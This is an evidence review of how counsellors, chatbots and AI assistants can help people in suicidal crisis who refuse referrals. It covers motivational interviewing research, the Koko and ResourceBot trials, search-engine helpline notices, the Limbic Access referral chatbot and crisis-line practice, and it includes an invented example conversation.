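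Two of the four basic skills counsellors use throughout are open questions and affirmations. An *open question*, such as "What would you want from somebody you talked to?", can't be answered with yes or no. An *affirmation* names a real strength or effort. The man had told nobody before he wrote to the assistant, so putting it into words deserves an affirmation.

A *reflection* is a statement that gives back what the person said. A simple one stays close to their words ("You're not going to call"), while a complex one guesses at the meaning behind them ("You've had enough of being told what to do"). A wrong guess does little harm if the person feels free to correct it. A *summary* gathers several things the person has said, and the counsellor chooses which to include.

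Counsellors also give information, but first they find out what the person already knows and ask permission to add to it. They then say it briefly and ask what the person makes of it. Researchers who score sessions count warnings, confrontation and unsolicited advice as inconsistent with the method. By that standard, giving a helpline number to someone who has just refused it is a mistake, although an assistant may still have good safety reasons for making sure the person has it.

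An interviewer can ask the person to rate, from 0 to 10, how important the change is to them and how confident they are that they could make it. The follow-up question matters more than the number. If they rate the importance of talking to someone at 3, "Why a 3 and not a 0?" prompts them to give reasons to do it, whereas "Why only a 3?" prompts reasons not to. Low importance and low confidence also call for different help. Someone who rates importance at 8 and confidence at 2 doesn't need more reasons to call, but may need a quiet room or a first sentence to say.

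### Why counsellors stopped calling it resistance

Early writing on the method used "resistance" for everything a client said against change. Counsellors now distinguish *sustain talk* (statements against change) from *discord* (trouble between the person and the helper). "I'd rather deal with this myself" is sustain talk, which is usually about "I" and the change. Signs of discord are usually about "you", as in "You're not listening" or "You're a chatbot, what would you know?", though a run of one-word answers may be another sign. A person can give a great deal of sustain talk while getting on well with the counsellor.

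The older term, "resistance", implied that the fault lay with the client. Miller and Rose describe a 1985 study in which clinicians alternated between directing clients and reflecting what they said. Resistance rose when they directed and fell when they reflected. If a counsellor can change a client's resistance within an hour, it is a poor description of the client's character. Sustain talk, in which clients argue against change, is also what one would expect from someone who is ambivalent.

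A counsellor who hears sustain talk acknowledges it without arguing, may say that the choice is the person's own, and then asks about their reasons for changing. When there is discord, the counsellor stops working on the change and repairs the conversation first, which may mean apologising, dropping the subject for a while or asking what the person would rather talk about. "I'm not calling that" could be sustain talk or discord. If the assistant has already given the number four times, it is probably discord, and asking the man to rate the importance of calling would only annoy him further.

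### Does the counsellor's style change what people say?

The theory behind the method is that the counsellor's style affects what the client says, which in turn predicts what the client does. There is randomised evidence that style affects what clients say. Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993), in *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking*, randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers to three groups. Two groups had an immediate two-session check-up, in which a counsellor went through the results of tests of their drinking, and the third group waited. In one check-up group, the counsellors tried to persuade clients that they needed to change and confronted their objections. In the other, the same counsellors listened and asked what concerned the client.

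Clients in the second version produced about twice as much change talk and half as much resistance. But the two styles did not differ in their overall effect on drinking, which fell 57% within six weeks and stayed down for a year. With roughly 14 people in each group, the trial could have detected only a large difference. Clients whose counsellor confronted them more drank more a year later (a correlation of 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match). This could mean that confrontation did harm, or that counsellors argued most with the clients least likely to change.

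*Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* examines individual replies in 66 sessions with patients who had schizophrenia. After a question about not taking the medicine, patients responded with sustain talk 58% of the time and change talk 8% of the time. After a question that covered both sides, they responded with sustain talk 19% of the time and change talk 36%. Affirmations and reminders that the choice was the patient's own led to a neutral reply about nine times out of ten, which surprised the researchers. Such remarks may still be worth making, for instance to prevent discord, but they did not bring out reasons for change by themselves.

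These figures show a difficulty with *barrier reduction*, which means asking what keeps a person from using a service and answering that concern. An assistant has to ask to know which concern to answer, but the obvious question, "Why don't you want to call?", invites the person to argue against calling. *Providing Unique Support for Health Study* includes a script for coaches whose participants are unsure about being contacted. The coach reflects both sides of the person's uncertainty, mentions other people who were wary, and asks whether there is anything about the check-ins the participant "might not be thrilled about". It seems a sensible compromise to ask one such question, answer the concern, and then ask why the person might want to call.

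*A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) pooled 36 studies, most of them about alcohol and drugs, with 3,025 participants. Counsellors who used more of the method's skills heard more change talk (a correlation of 0.55), but also more sustain talk (0.40), partly because longer sessions contain more of all three. When the analysis used proportions instead of counts, counsellors who kept more closely to the method still heard a higher share of change talk, but the correlation was only 0.11.

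### Does what people say predict what they do?

The second link, between what clients say and what they later do, is weaker than the theory suggests. In the pooled studies, the amount of change talk had no relation to later behaviour (−0.01). More sustain talk predicted worse outcomes (0.19), and a higher share of change talk predicted less of the risky behaviour (−0.16). Multiplying the two links, 0.11 by 0.16, gives a rough estimate of the counsellor's influence through the client's words of about 0.02, which is close to zero. The counsellor's empathy did not predict outcomes, but most counsellors in these trials scored well for empathy, and with so little variation an effect would be hard to detect.

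The kind and strength of a person's statements about change may matter more than their number. The psycholinguist Paul Amrhein rated the strength of what drug users said during sessions, and separated desire, ability, reasons and need from commitment. Roughly, "I want to cut back" expresses desire and "I swear I will never use" expresses commitment. Only commitment predicted abstinence directly, and it did so when it grew stronger during the session, especially towards the end. Miller and Rose report that researchers found similar patterns with cocaine users and gamblers. In an emergency department study of drinkers, however, statements about ability predicted the outcome and commitment did not. Magill, Bernstein and Hoadley (2019), in *Do what you say and say what you are going to do*, also conclude that some kinds of statement predict outcomes better than others.

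Amrhein's recordings came from a trial in which motivational interviewing had shown no overall benefit, and they suggest one reason. A manual required the therapist to present test results early in the single session and ask for a change plan at the end. Among the 72% of clients who did well, commitment rose fairly steadily. Among the rest, it fell when the therapist presented the results and dropped back to zero when the therapist asked for the plan. Miller, who had written the manual, and Rose concluded that these clients weren't ready and that the therapists had pushed ahead anyway. An assistant that must show a crisis number whenever a user writes certain words is following a similar rule. The comparison is imperfect because an assistant shouldn't withhold the number from someone in danger, but it can show the number without asking the user to promise to ring.

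Miller and Rose also doubt that change talk itself causes change. Chanting "I will change" a hundred times would probably achieve nothing. They think a private decision more likely produces both the words and the behaviour, in which case change talk is a sign that the person has decided. People can also say what the counsellor wants to hear. In Amrhein's study, clients who later lied about their drug use had shown the same wavering commitment as those who admitted it. Rewarding a model for eliciting change talk may therefore not teach it to help people change.

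### Trials that followed people into treatment

Most trials of motivational interviewing measure drinking, drug use or another habit. Fewer measure whether people started treatment, which is closer to the problem of referral. In one of these, from 1988, Miller's team expected the check-up for drinkers to bring more of them into treatment. Clients were no more likely to seek treatment than people on a waiting list, but they cut down their drinking on their own, and a second trial had the same result. Some people who confide in an assistant about ordinary distress may likewise improve without a referral, but it would be reckless to count on this with someone who is suicidal.

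The method did better with people who were entering treatment for addiction. In three trials, a single session at the start doubled the rate of abstinence three to six months later, though these clients had already come for treatment. *Digital Interventions to Enhance Readiness for Psychological Therapy* calls the method arguably the best-established way to prepare people for therapy.

Karen Seal and colleagues (2012) tested motivational interviewing by phone with 73 American veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan who had screened positive for a mental health problem and were not in treatment. Half received four sessions of it, and the others had four neutral check-in calls. In the first group 62% started treatment, compared with 26% in the second. This is the most encouraging result for an assistant, because the conversations took place at a distance with people who weren't seeking care. But the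 first group also received a more personal referral, which may explain part of the difference. *Reducing Alcohol Misuse and Promoting Treatment Initiation Among Veterans*, a trial protocol, describes an intervention without a counsellor. Veterans complete one session of video, audio and text on their phones, built around their own values and goals, and the researchers follow them for a year.

Lawrence and colleagues (2017) pooled 14 randomised trials of motivational interviewing before mental health treatment and found that it improved attendance, most of all among people who were not seeking treatment. This fits Seal's result, though few people in these studies were in a suicidal crisis.

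The best test with suicidal patients is less clear. For *Effect of a Motivational Interviewing–Based Intervention on Initiation of Mental Health Treatment*, Grupp-Phelan, Stevens and colleagues (2019) recruited 12- to 17-year-olds who had come to two children's hospitals in Ohio for a physical complaint and then screened positive for suicide risk. None had seen a mental health professional in the previous 90 days, and 159 were included in the analysis. One group received a mental health assessment and a referral. With the other group, social workers held a motivational interviewing session with a parent present, discussed barriers to treatment, made a referral and followed up by phone, whether or not the family showed any interest in treatment.

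After two months, agency records showed that 29.7% of the interviewing group and 19.3% of the comparison group had started treatment. Parents reported higher figures, 50.9% and 34.9%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 25 percentage points or more. After six months, the figures in the agency records were 50.0% and 29.3%, a significant difference. However, the six-month comparison was not in the original analysis plan, and many families had dropped out by then. The two groups did not differ in suicidal thoughts or depression at either point.

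Several parents said that long waiting lists had kept their child from starting within two months, which could explain why the difference appeared late. If so, the conversation may have persuaded families to seek care that wasn't yet available. The follow-up calls could equally have caused the difference, since a social worker rang the day before the appointment and helped when a plan fell through. At two months, the intervention seemed to help white, non-Hispanic teenagers (36.7% against 7.7%) but not the others (23.5% against 29.0%), though these subgroups were small. The social workers' skill was only just above what experts define as beginner level. Janssen and colleagues cite this trial as evidence that the method motivates suicidal people to enter care, a stronger claim than the trial's planned analysis supports.

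Peter Britton and colleagues tested a version of motivational interviewing that addresses the wish to die. According to Janssen and colleagues, Britton's randomised trial of 132 veterans with suicidal thoughts found no benefit from adding one or two sessions to usual care. Veterans in the interviewing group were 41% less likely to report suicidal thoughts six months later, but the difference could have been due to chance. Usual care was already intensive, with hospital treatment, medication, family counselling and safety planning, which left little room for one or two conversations to help further.

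Janssen and colleagues studied a setting much closer to an assistant, the chat service of the Dutch national helpline 113 Suicide Prevention. They compared chats with 756 visitors, held before and after counsellors had about seven hours of training in motivational interviewing. Visitors felt less suicidal after a chat, but the improvement was the same under the old and new approaches. The counsellors had learned the techniques, and 93% of their responses were consistent with the method. Yet on average only 40% of what visitors said for or against change was in favour of it ("change talk"), against a benchmark of 78% from another setting. The researchers suspect that the training was too short, that typing is slow, and that people in such distress need to express a lot of despair first. They did not ask whether visitors later sought other help, so they may have missed an effect there.

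The researchers would have judged the training a success if they had scored only the counsellors. They noticed the problem because they also coded what the visitors said. Miller and Rose describe a similar case, in which clinicians believed they had learned the method after a workshop, but recordings showed only modest changes and no difference in how clients responded.

### Language models as motivational interviewers

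Karve, Calpey and colleagues (2025), in *New Doc on the Block*, found 15 studies of software that delivers all or part of motivational interviewing. Nine used chatbots that follow fixed rules, and four used large language models. Six checked whether the software kept to the method, and generally reported moderate to high adherence. Users often found the software supportive and nonjudgemental, but many studies noted weaknesses in empathy and emotional nuance.

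Current language models can produce reflections with little difficulty. *Alignment of Large Language Model Responses With Human Therapists in Motivational Interviewing* (Teferra, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on transcripts of 154 sessions, a mix of real counselling, role-plays and demonstrations. The model wrote its own reply at each of 3,706 points where the therapist had spoken. An automated tool gave the replies an average of 0.72 out of 1 for how well they suited the conversation. They scored only 0.29 for similarity to the therapist's actual words, where 1 means identical. The two scores were almost unrelated, so it isn't clear what either indicates about quality.

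The differences in strategy are more informative. In the lowest-scoring cases, the model kept empathising and reflecting where therapists clarified a detail, asked a direct question or ended the session. Its replies were also much longer. A counsellor following a manual may move to planning too early, but a model like this one might never do so, and a reluctant user could have a warm, hour-long conversation without getting any closer to help from another person. Newer models are far more capable, and developers can tell them to write less, but this does not show that they move on at the right moment.

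The study could not test whether the model brings out change talk, because the client in each transcript was responding to the human therapist. Karve and colleagues list readiness, confidence and intention to quit among the outcomes of their 15 studies, but no count of what users said for and against change. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change*, likewise aimed to make Chinese-language models give replies that fit the method's principles. These are *compliance measures*, scores for whether the software follows a rubric, and the Dutch counsellors would have done well on most of them.

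Only three of the review's 15 studies reported substantial changes in behaviour. The three randomised trials all compared chatbots for smokers, and two of them compared a motivational chatbot with a confrontational one. They measured surrogates for quitting, such as motivation or intention to quit and the user's relationship with the chatbot. Outside this review, *Large language models for promoting physical activity* includes a controlled trial with objective data on behaviour, but exercise is very different from a suicidal crisis. The closest match to the case of a reluctant patient is the work on Alex, a chatbot that encourages people who screen positive for an eating disorder to seek treatment. Its designers had tested it for ease of use with 21 people. None of these studies followed suicidal users to see whether a language model's motivational interviewing led them to human help.

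### A worked conversation

In this invented example, a woman has told an assistant that she has thought about suicide all week. The assistant has given her the crisis line number and mentioned the hospital. The table starts with her next message and shows a worse reply beside each better one.

| She writes | Better reply | Move | Worse reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hospitals only make it worse." | "It sounds as if you've been in one, and came out worse than you went in." | Complex reflection (engaging) | "Hospitals save lives. Please give it another chance." |
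| "Nine days. They took my phone and nobody talked to me." | "Nine days, and nobody talked to you. I want to ask you something directly. Are you thinking of killing yourself tonight?" | Simple reflection, then a closed question about safety | "I'm sorry you felt that way. Most patients find it helpful." |
| "Not tonight. I just can't go on like this." | "Thank you for telling me. You don't want another stay like that one, and you can't go on like this. Could we talk about what kind of help you could stand?" | Reflection of both sides, ending on the change talk; asking permission (focusing) | "Why won't you let anyone help you?" |
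| "So you can give me the hotline again?" | "I did bring it up too soon, and I'm sorry. Whether you talk to anyone is your decision. If you ever did, what would they have to do differently?" | Repair of discord, then an open question (evoking) | "I have to give you the number because I care about your safety." |
| "Actually listen. My sister used to, before she moved." | "You know what helps you. What was it like after you'd talked to her?" | Affirmation, then an open question about the change talk | "Great! Call your sister now." |
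| "I could sleep, usually. But I don't tell her things any more." | "From 0 to 10, how important is it to you that somebody knows how bad this week has been?" | Importance question | "You should tell her. She'd be glad you called." |
| "Maybe a 5." | "Why a 5 and not a 0?" | Follow-up that asks for change talk | "Why only a 5?" |
| "Last time nobody knew until I had no choices left. But if I tell someone, they'll send the police." | "You'd like a say in it this time. May I tell you what I know about crisis lines and the police?" | Reflection of the change talk; asking permission to inform | "The crisis line is confidential. Nobody will come." |
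| "Go on." | "Most conversations end without anyone coming. A counsellor can send emergency services without your consent if they think your life is in immediate danger. What do you make of that?" | Brief information, then a question about it | Six paragraphs on how crisis lines work |
| "Better than I thought. I might text my sister tomorrow." | "You want someone who listens, and you want a say before things get worse. Texting her was your idea. What could you write? And what will you do if tonight gets harder before then?" | Summary, then planning | "Tomorrow may be too late. Call the crisis line now." |

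The second reply departs from the method, since a counsellor would normally avoid a yes-or-no question so early. But the assistant needs the answer to decide whether there is time for the rest of the method. If she had said yes, it would have needed to stop exploring her reasons and deal with the danger.

Her fourth message shows discord, which the assistant repairs before asking anything else. The worse reply to that message defends the assistant and repeats what annoyed her, though it may be well meant. The worse reply about the police is false, though it is the most tempting because it might get her to call tonight.

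By the end, she is closer to contacting her sister than the crisis line. Her sister still counts as human help, and the last question lets her choose the line as her plan for the night. The assistant could also ask the second scale question, how confident she is that she will send the text. If she says 3, the plan needs more work, perhaps a shorter message or a time of day when her sister is likely to be free.

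The woman is easier to talk to than many real users would be. She offers a reason for change almost every time the assistant asks for one, while the visitors to the Dutch helpline mostly argued against changing. If a user answered the importance question with a 0, the assistant could ask what would have to happen for it to become a 1, or accept the answer and go back to listening. Other users would close the chat after the second reply. If this woman had done that, she would at least have had the phone number, because the assistant gave it to her before the conversation in the table began.

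## Automated messages that raise the use of crisis services

A conversation like the one in the table takes ten exchanges. Barrier reduction can be much shorter, and simple software can do it with prewritten answers. Jaroszewski and colleagues tested this in 2017 on Koko, the peer-support app. Their experiment is one of the closest so far to the problem of a user who refuses help.

### The Koko trial

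Koko ran inside messaging services such as Facebook Messenger. Users wrote short posts about something stressful, and other users suggested different ways of seeing it. No clinician took part. Koko did not record ages, but the average age in a separate survey of its users that year was 18.

The app randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions as soon as they opened it. Software then checked each post for signs that the writer might be in imminent danger from themselves or from someone abusing them. If the software's classification was uncertain, three trained moderators decided. The system flagged 1,580 users, 775 in the treatment group and 805 in the control group. In earlier tests on posts labelled by people, the software had caught only 64% of the crisis posts, so the trial probably left out many users in trouble.

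A scripted chatbot called KokoBot asked the flagged users what was wrong, then showed them all a list of crisis services for their country and problem. The control group then went back to the app. KokoBot asked the treatment group one more question, "Be honest, how likely are you to try the resources I just shared?" People who answered "very likely" also went back to the app, because the researchers thought it unethical to delay someone who was ready to seek help. The others saw a menu of five reasons for not using a service and could tap any of them to read a short answer.

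To build the menu, the researchers asked thousands of Koko users why they had ignored the crisis services on the list, then sorted a random 245 of the replies. They wrote sympathetic answers to these concerns. The answers often mentioned other users who had felt the same and acknowledged that the concern had merit before correcting any misconception. For example, a user who feared the police read that crisis lines send emergency services in less than 1% of cases.

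The researchers deliberately left out one common reason for not seeking help. About 13% of the 245 replies came from people who thought they were not really in danger and could handle things themselves. The researchers worried that contradicting these people, some of whom might be right, would make them less likely to seek help. This precaution was sensible, but it means the trial did not test a response to people who want to manage alone.

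Only 21.8% of the treatment group said they were very likely to use a service. Among the rest, who could choose more than one answer, 53.1% chose "I just want to chat", 42.5% did not want the police called, 30.7% felt that their thoughts were too intense, 19.7% did not trust professionals and 13.7% had no phone. The paper's abstract mentions only the first and third as the most common, which understates the fear of the police.

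Five hours after showing the list, KokoBot asked whether the person had tried any of the services. Among those who replied, 48.9% of the treatment group said yes, compared with 39.8% of the control group. This is a relative rise of 23% (confidence interval 3% to 46%), or one extra person saying yes for every 11 who got the treatment.

Reluctance was a poor guide to what people did next. Of those who had doubted that they would use a service, 43.3% later said they had tried one, while 31% of the "very likely" group had not. The doubters' rate was even slightly higher than that of the whole control group, which must have included some willing people. If the control group had the same share of willing people as the treatment group, and they used services at the same rate, then only about 32% of its reluctant members tried one, and the treatment raised the rate among reluctant users by nearly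 12 percentage points. The trial cannot confirm this estimate, because KokoBot never asked the control group how likely they were to use a service.

### How far to trust the result

The biggest weakness is that only 652 of the 1,580 users answered the follow-up. The table shows how the result changes with different assumptions about the other 928.

| Assumption about those who did not answer | Treatment group | Control group | Difference (percentage points) |
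|---|---|---|---|
| They acted like those who answered | 48.9% | 39.8% | +9 |
| None of them tried a service | 20.5% | 16.1% | +4 |
| All in the treatment group did, and none in the control group | 78.6% | 16.1% | +62 |
| None in the treatment group did, and all in the control group | 20.5% | 75.5% | −55 |

The last two rows are absurd as guesses, but the data alone can't rule them out. Much less extreme assumptions would be enough to cancel the effect. If control users who didn't answer tried a service at the same rate as those who did, that rate would be 40%. The benefit would then disappear if 33% of the treatment users who didn't answer had tried one. A gap of that size is possible, because people who had just told KokoBot that they would probably use a service may have been more embarrassed to come back and admit that they hadn't.

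Other details are more reassuring. The two groups answered at almost the same rate (41.9% and 40.6%), and estimating the missing answers from what the researchers knew about each user gave nearly the same result. The similar rates are also weak evidence that the extra question did not drive people away. About three quarters of those who answered rated KokoBot as good, with no significant difference between the groups.

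The outcome is vague because "try" could mean a long conversation with a counsellor or a tap on a link, and more than 40% of the people who said yes have no specific service recorded. Users who had told KokoBot it had flagged them by mistake reported trying a service about as often as everyone else (40.7%). The researchers suspect that some of them really were in crisis and had denied it, perhaps for fear of the police. That may be true, but some may have said yes after only looking at the list. The typical user answered about 11 hours after seeing the list, so the trial can't show whether anyone was safer a week later.

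It is also unclear which part of the treatment worked. Neither the reason a user chose nor the number of answers they read predicted whether they tried a service, although the groups were too small to settle this. If the answers worked by correcting mistaken beliefs, one might expect some to work better than others. The question about likelihood could also have had an effect by itself, since asking people whether they will do something sometimes makes them do it.

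One of the three researchers, Robert Morris, co-founded Koko, a for-profit company that provides safety services to social networks. The other two were at Harvard, and the funding came from charitable sources. The messages probably helped a little, but a second trial that used records from the crisis services would be more useful than any further analysis of this one.

### Two attempts to build on it

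Morris also worked on a later randomised trial, which offered people self-help instead of answering their objections. Many social media platforms automatically show a hotline to anyone who posts or searches for a word such as "suicide". The trial, reported in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023), tested whether young people would use crisis services more if the platform also offered a single-session intervention, a self-help course that people can finish in one sitting. Koko's courses take five to eight minutes, according to Dobias, Morris and Schleider (2022). This approach suits people who feel too hopeless to contact anyone, because a little relief might make it seem possible.

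In *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (2024), Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues cite the original Koko trial and a similar one as evidence that short automated interventions can raise the reported use of crisis services. They adapted Koko's messages for people who were answering questions about suicidal thoughts on their phones several times a day. Their 74 participants were American adults from an online research panel who had thought about suicide in the past week. ResourceBot appeared, at most once a day, when someone rated their intent to kill themselves at 2 or more out of 10. It checked that the person was distressed, offered services to call or text, asked what might stop them from using one, and gave a short answer. This time the menu of reasons included "I can handle it on my own".

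Over two weeks, ResourceBot appeared 221 times to 36 people, who opened it and responded 87% of the time. Those who later rated it found it easy to use. But in surveys sent an hour after each response, no one reported using a crisis service. The reasons they gave were that they didn't think a crisis service would help (46% of surveys) and that they had handled things on their own (42%). A separate daily survey recorded one call to a crisis line during the study.

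ResourceBot would have looked like a success if the researchers had measured only engagement and satisfaction. But it isn't clear that it failed, because the study had no control group. With 36 people, a result of zero is also compatible with a true rate as high as one in ten. About half the responses came from people who had just rated their intent at 4 or below, some of whom may not have needed a crisis line, but people with higher intent answered similarly.

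The difference from Koko's results probably has more to do with the participants than with the messages. Even Koko's control group, who saw only a list, reported 40% use. Many of ResourceBot's participants already knew about crisis lines and had a low opinion of them. Of the 74, 25 had called one and 16 had texted one, and those who had done so rated the help at just over 1 out of 5. Before ResourceBot appeared, 49 had said that a crisis line would not help them. Koko's method corrects wrong beliefs about a service, so it does little for someone whose low opinion comes from experience.

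ResourceBot's question about whether people would prefer to call or text is worth copying. In the study, they chose texting 81 times and calling 19 times. Koko's users also reported trying a text line more than three times as often as a phone line. An assistant that says "call 988" therefore offers many users the option they like less, even though 988 also takes texts.

### Notices above search results

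Search engines have made cold referrals for much longer than AI assistants have. Since about 2010, they have shown a box with a helpline number above the results when someone searches for certain words about suicide. In *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019) studied whether these boxes change what people search for next. At the time, Google showed them in the United States, Britain, Hong Kong and Taiwan, while Bing showed them only in the United States and Britain. If the boxes mattered, Bing's users in Hong Kong and Taiwan should have behaved differently from Google's.

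The boxes did not measurably change what people searched for next. In Taiwan, 80% of Bing users and 76% of Google users made another suicide-related search, a difference that could easily be chance. Bing users who clicked on the box were about as likely to search again as those who didn't (38.6% and 40.1%). People were somewhat more likely to look for suicide prevention afterwards when more of the ordinary results they saw discouraged suicide, and this was the only factor that predicted those searches.

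But the researchers measured searches, not calls, so someone who read the number in the box and rang it without clicking anything would count as unaffected. Ajmani and colleagues write that referral through search engines is largely ineffective at getting people to use helplines, but a study of searches can't support a claim that strong. A fairer conclusion is that the boxes do no visible harm and their benefit is unknown.

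*Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) describes a US campaign that advertised the national hotline to people who searched for phrases about suicide. Over 16 days, Google displayed the advertisement 16,505 times. People clicked on it 664 times, and 101 calls followed, at a cost of $13.57 per call. The usual helpline box was probably on many of the same pages, so some callers may have scrolled past the number there and then used the advertisement. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of the 101 calls would have happened anyway.

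In a second campaign, in Australia, the advertisement led to a website with stories from people who had been suicidal, calming activities, and descriptions of what to expect from each support service. People who searched for help clicked on the advertisement 6.3% of the time, compared with 3.5% for those who searched for phrases such as "I want to die". This looks like help-negation, although people in the second group who clicked were at least as likely to use the site. The researchers counted any visit longer than two minutes as a success, so the results give little indication of how many people reached a human.

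### A chatbot that makes the referral

The largest study of software and referral comes from England, where the health service offers free talking therapy for anxiety and depression and most patients refer themselves. They usually ring the local service or fill in a form on its website. *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI*, a post by the makers of the chatbot Limbic Access, says that it "pops up when a user visits a service website". The chatbot collects the person's details, asks standard questions about their symptoms, and sends everything to the service, so the person has made the referral by the end of the chat. The next step is then up to the service, as in the quitline trials in Houston.

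*Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment* (Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2023) compared 14 local services that adopted the chatbot with 14 similar ones that used web forms. The study counted about 129,400 referrals in the three months before and after each launch. Referrals rose by 15% at the services with the chatbot and by 6% at the others.

The true difference may be slightly larger. The Mental Elf's *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?*, a British research website's review of the published version, gives the counts. Referrals rose from 30,690 to 36,070 at the chatbot services, an increase of 17.5%. Dividing the increase by the later total instead of the earlier one gives the researchers' figure of 15%. At the comparison services, referrals rose from 30,425 to 32,240, or 6.0%. If the chatbot services had grown at that rate, they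 would have received about 3,500 fewer referrals.

Referrals grew faster among people who often face more barriers to care. In the published version, they rose by 39% among Asian patients and 40% among Black patients at the chatbot services, compared with 8% and 4% at the other services. Referrals from non-binary people rose by 179%, though an increase that large usually means the starting number was small.

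The share of patients who went on to have an assessment did not change noticeably compared with the other services, and neither did waiting times. This matters because more referrals would do little good if the extra people never saw a therapist. The evidence is better than most on automated messages because it comes from the health service's own records and follows people past the referral to the assessment.

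The study was not randomised, however, and services that buy a chatbot may also be trying harder to attract patients. The chatbot opened by itself, while visitors had to find the web form, so the gain may have come from the chatbot being easier to notice and not from the conversation. All the researchers worked for Limbic or took payment from it. In a separate randomised test, people preferred the chatbot to a web form and to a simpler chatbot without AI, but they were only imagining that they needed therapy.

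NICE, which advises England's health service on treatments, reports in *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025) that about 40% of talking therapy services now use Limbic Access. NICE allows them to keep using it for three years while the company gathers more evidence. It noted that most of the evidence so far came from companies or people connected with them. It also noted that little is known about what happens to people whom services turn away or send elsewhere. This gap matters most for suicidal people, because these services are meant for common conditions such as anxiety and depression and may judge someone in crisis unsuitable.

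Everyone in the study had already visited a therapy service's website. They were far more willing to seek help than a man who writes "I'm not calling that", so the chatbot's results are evidence about making a referral easy for people who want one.

### What a free conversation could add or spoil

Koko and ResourceBot both gave people the crisis services before asking about their doubts, so nobody had to explain themselves to get a number. They asked once why the person was reluctant, answered briefly and stopped. A language model could easily do the same. This would also avoid the repetition that annoyed R52, the respondent who went to bed after the chatbot kept recommending a helpline.

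A free conversation could deal with reasons that aren't on a menu. The carer who feared leaving a husband with Alzheimer's disease alone, for example, would find nothing on Koko's menu about who could stay with him. If someone tells ResourceBot that a crisis line won't help, they get the same text whether they have never called one or had a bad call last month. A language model can ask which it was. If they have never called, it could correct a wrong belief about crisis lines. If they had a bad call, it could suggest a different service or ask whether a friend could help.

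A conversation might also address the reason that Koko left out, "I can handle it". Some people who used Limbic Access commented afterwards that answering its questions had made them realise they needed treatment, and Asian and Black patients mentioned this more often than white patients. The evidence is thin, since the comments averaged about 50 characters and software sorted them into themes with only moderate accuracy. But it suggests that an assistant could respond without contradicting the person, by asking how they have been sleeping, how long this has gone on and what they have tried, and letting them judge from their answers whether they are handling it.

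The most popular reason on Koko, "I just want to chat", is harder for a language model to handle than for a script. KokoBot could not hold much of a conversation, so users who wanted one had to look elsewhere, such as a crisis text line. A fluent assistant already gives a user who wants to chat a conversation, and the better it listens, the less reason the user may have to leave it for a stranger. The assistant therefore needs to suggest something it cannot provide itself, such as someone who could visit tomorrow.

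Factual statements are also less reliable in free conversation. The Koko researchers could check every sentence about the police before anyone read it, and every user who tapped that reason saw the same text. A language model writes a new answer each time, and may understate a risk or promise too much when a frightened user presses for reassurance. Developers could reduce this danger by having the model base its statements about each service on a short text the service has approved, while leaving it free to ask questions and choose which facts are relevant. The assistant would also be easier to test, because researchers could change one approved answer at a time and see whether more people reached help.

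## What crisis lines do when a caller refuses further help

A person who contacts a crisis line has accepted one kind of help but may still refuse everything the counsellor suggests next. In a study of 646 calls to the Veterans Crisis Line, which serves former members of the US armed forces, 16% ended with the crisis unresolved or the caller turning down a referral. Counsellors have dealt with such refusals for decades and have methods beyond repeating the suggestion, but few researchers have tested these methods properly. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reviewed 33 studies, only two of them randomised trials, and judged most of the rest to be at high risk of bias. The counsellors and other helpers in all the research below were human.

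### The course of a call

The basic pattern of a call is more than fifty years old. Draper and McKeon (2024) trace it to volunteers at a suicide prevention centre in Los Angeles, who built rapport with the caller, assessed the danger and worked out a plan with the caller. By 1971, more than 200 American centres were operating, many on the same model.

Counsellors today begin by listening and showing that they have understood. They then ask directly whether the caller is thinking of suicide. Under the standards that Joiner, Kalafat and colleagues (2007) wrote for the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, which became 988, counsellors consider four things: the desire to die, the intent to act on it, the capability to act, and "buffers" such as close ties to other people. Desire alone is fairly common and does not count as imminent danger.

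The counsellor then looks for a step the caller will accept. Lifeline policy favours the least invasive step that will keep the caller safe. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016) covers 491 calls in which counsellors judged the caller to be at imminent risk. The 132 counsellors, at eight centres, filled in a form after every such call for much of 2012. The table shows the main steps in those calls. A single call could include several.

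| Step | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| Caller agreed to do something at once to reduce the danger, such as making a safety plan | 43.6% |
| Caller agreed to a follow-up call from the centre | 28.9% |
| Caller agreed to involve another person in keeping them safe | 25.5% |
| Caller agreed to let the centre send emergency services | 19.1% |
| Caller agreed to make their surroundings safer | 13.2% |
| Caller agreed to see a mobile crisis team | 4.5% |
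| Caller agreed to go to a hospital or walk-in clinic alone | 4.3% |
| Counsellor sent emergency services without consent | 24.6% |

Callers agreed to at least one step in 76.4% of these calls. They rarely agreed to take themselves to a hospital, but many accepted a smaller step. In 39.1% of calls, the counsellor judged that the danger had fallen enough to make emergency services unnecessary. Counsellors reported these figures, and nobody assigned the steps at random, so the figures describe what counsellors do but don't show which steps work.

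### What researchers heard when they listened in

Counsellors do not always follow the pattern. In 2003 and 2004, Brian Mishara and colleagues listened silently to 2,611 calls to 14 American centres. In *Comparing models of helper behavior to actual practice in telephone crisis intervention* (2007), they report that quality varied greatly between centres and that helpers did not systematically assess suicide risk. Hoffberg and colleagues add that in about half of the crisis calls, the helper never asked about suicidal thoughts. In 15.6%, the helper fell below minimum standards, for example by showing no empathy, and in four calls the helper told the caller to go ahead with suicide. Twice the researchers had to start an emergency rescue themselves because the helper had not.

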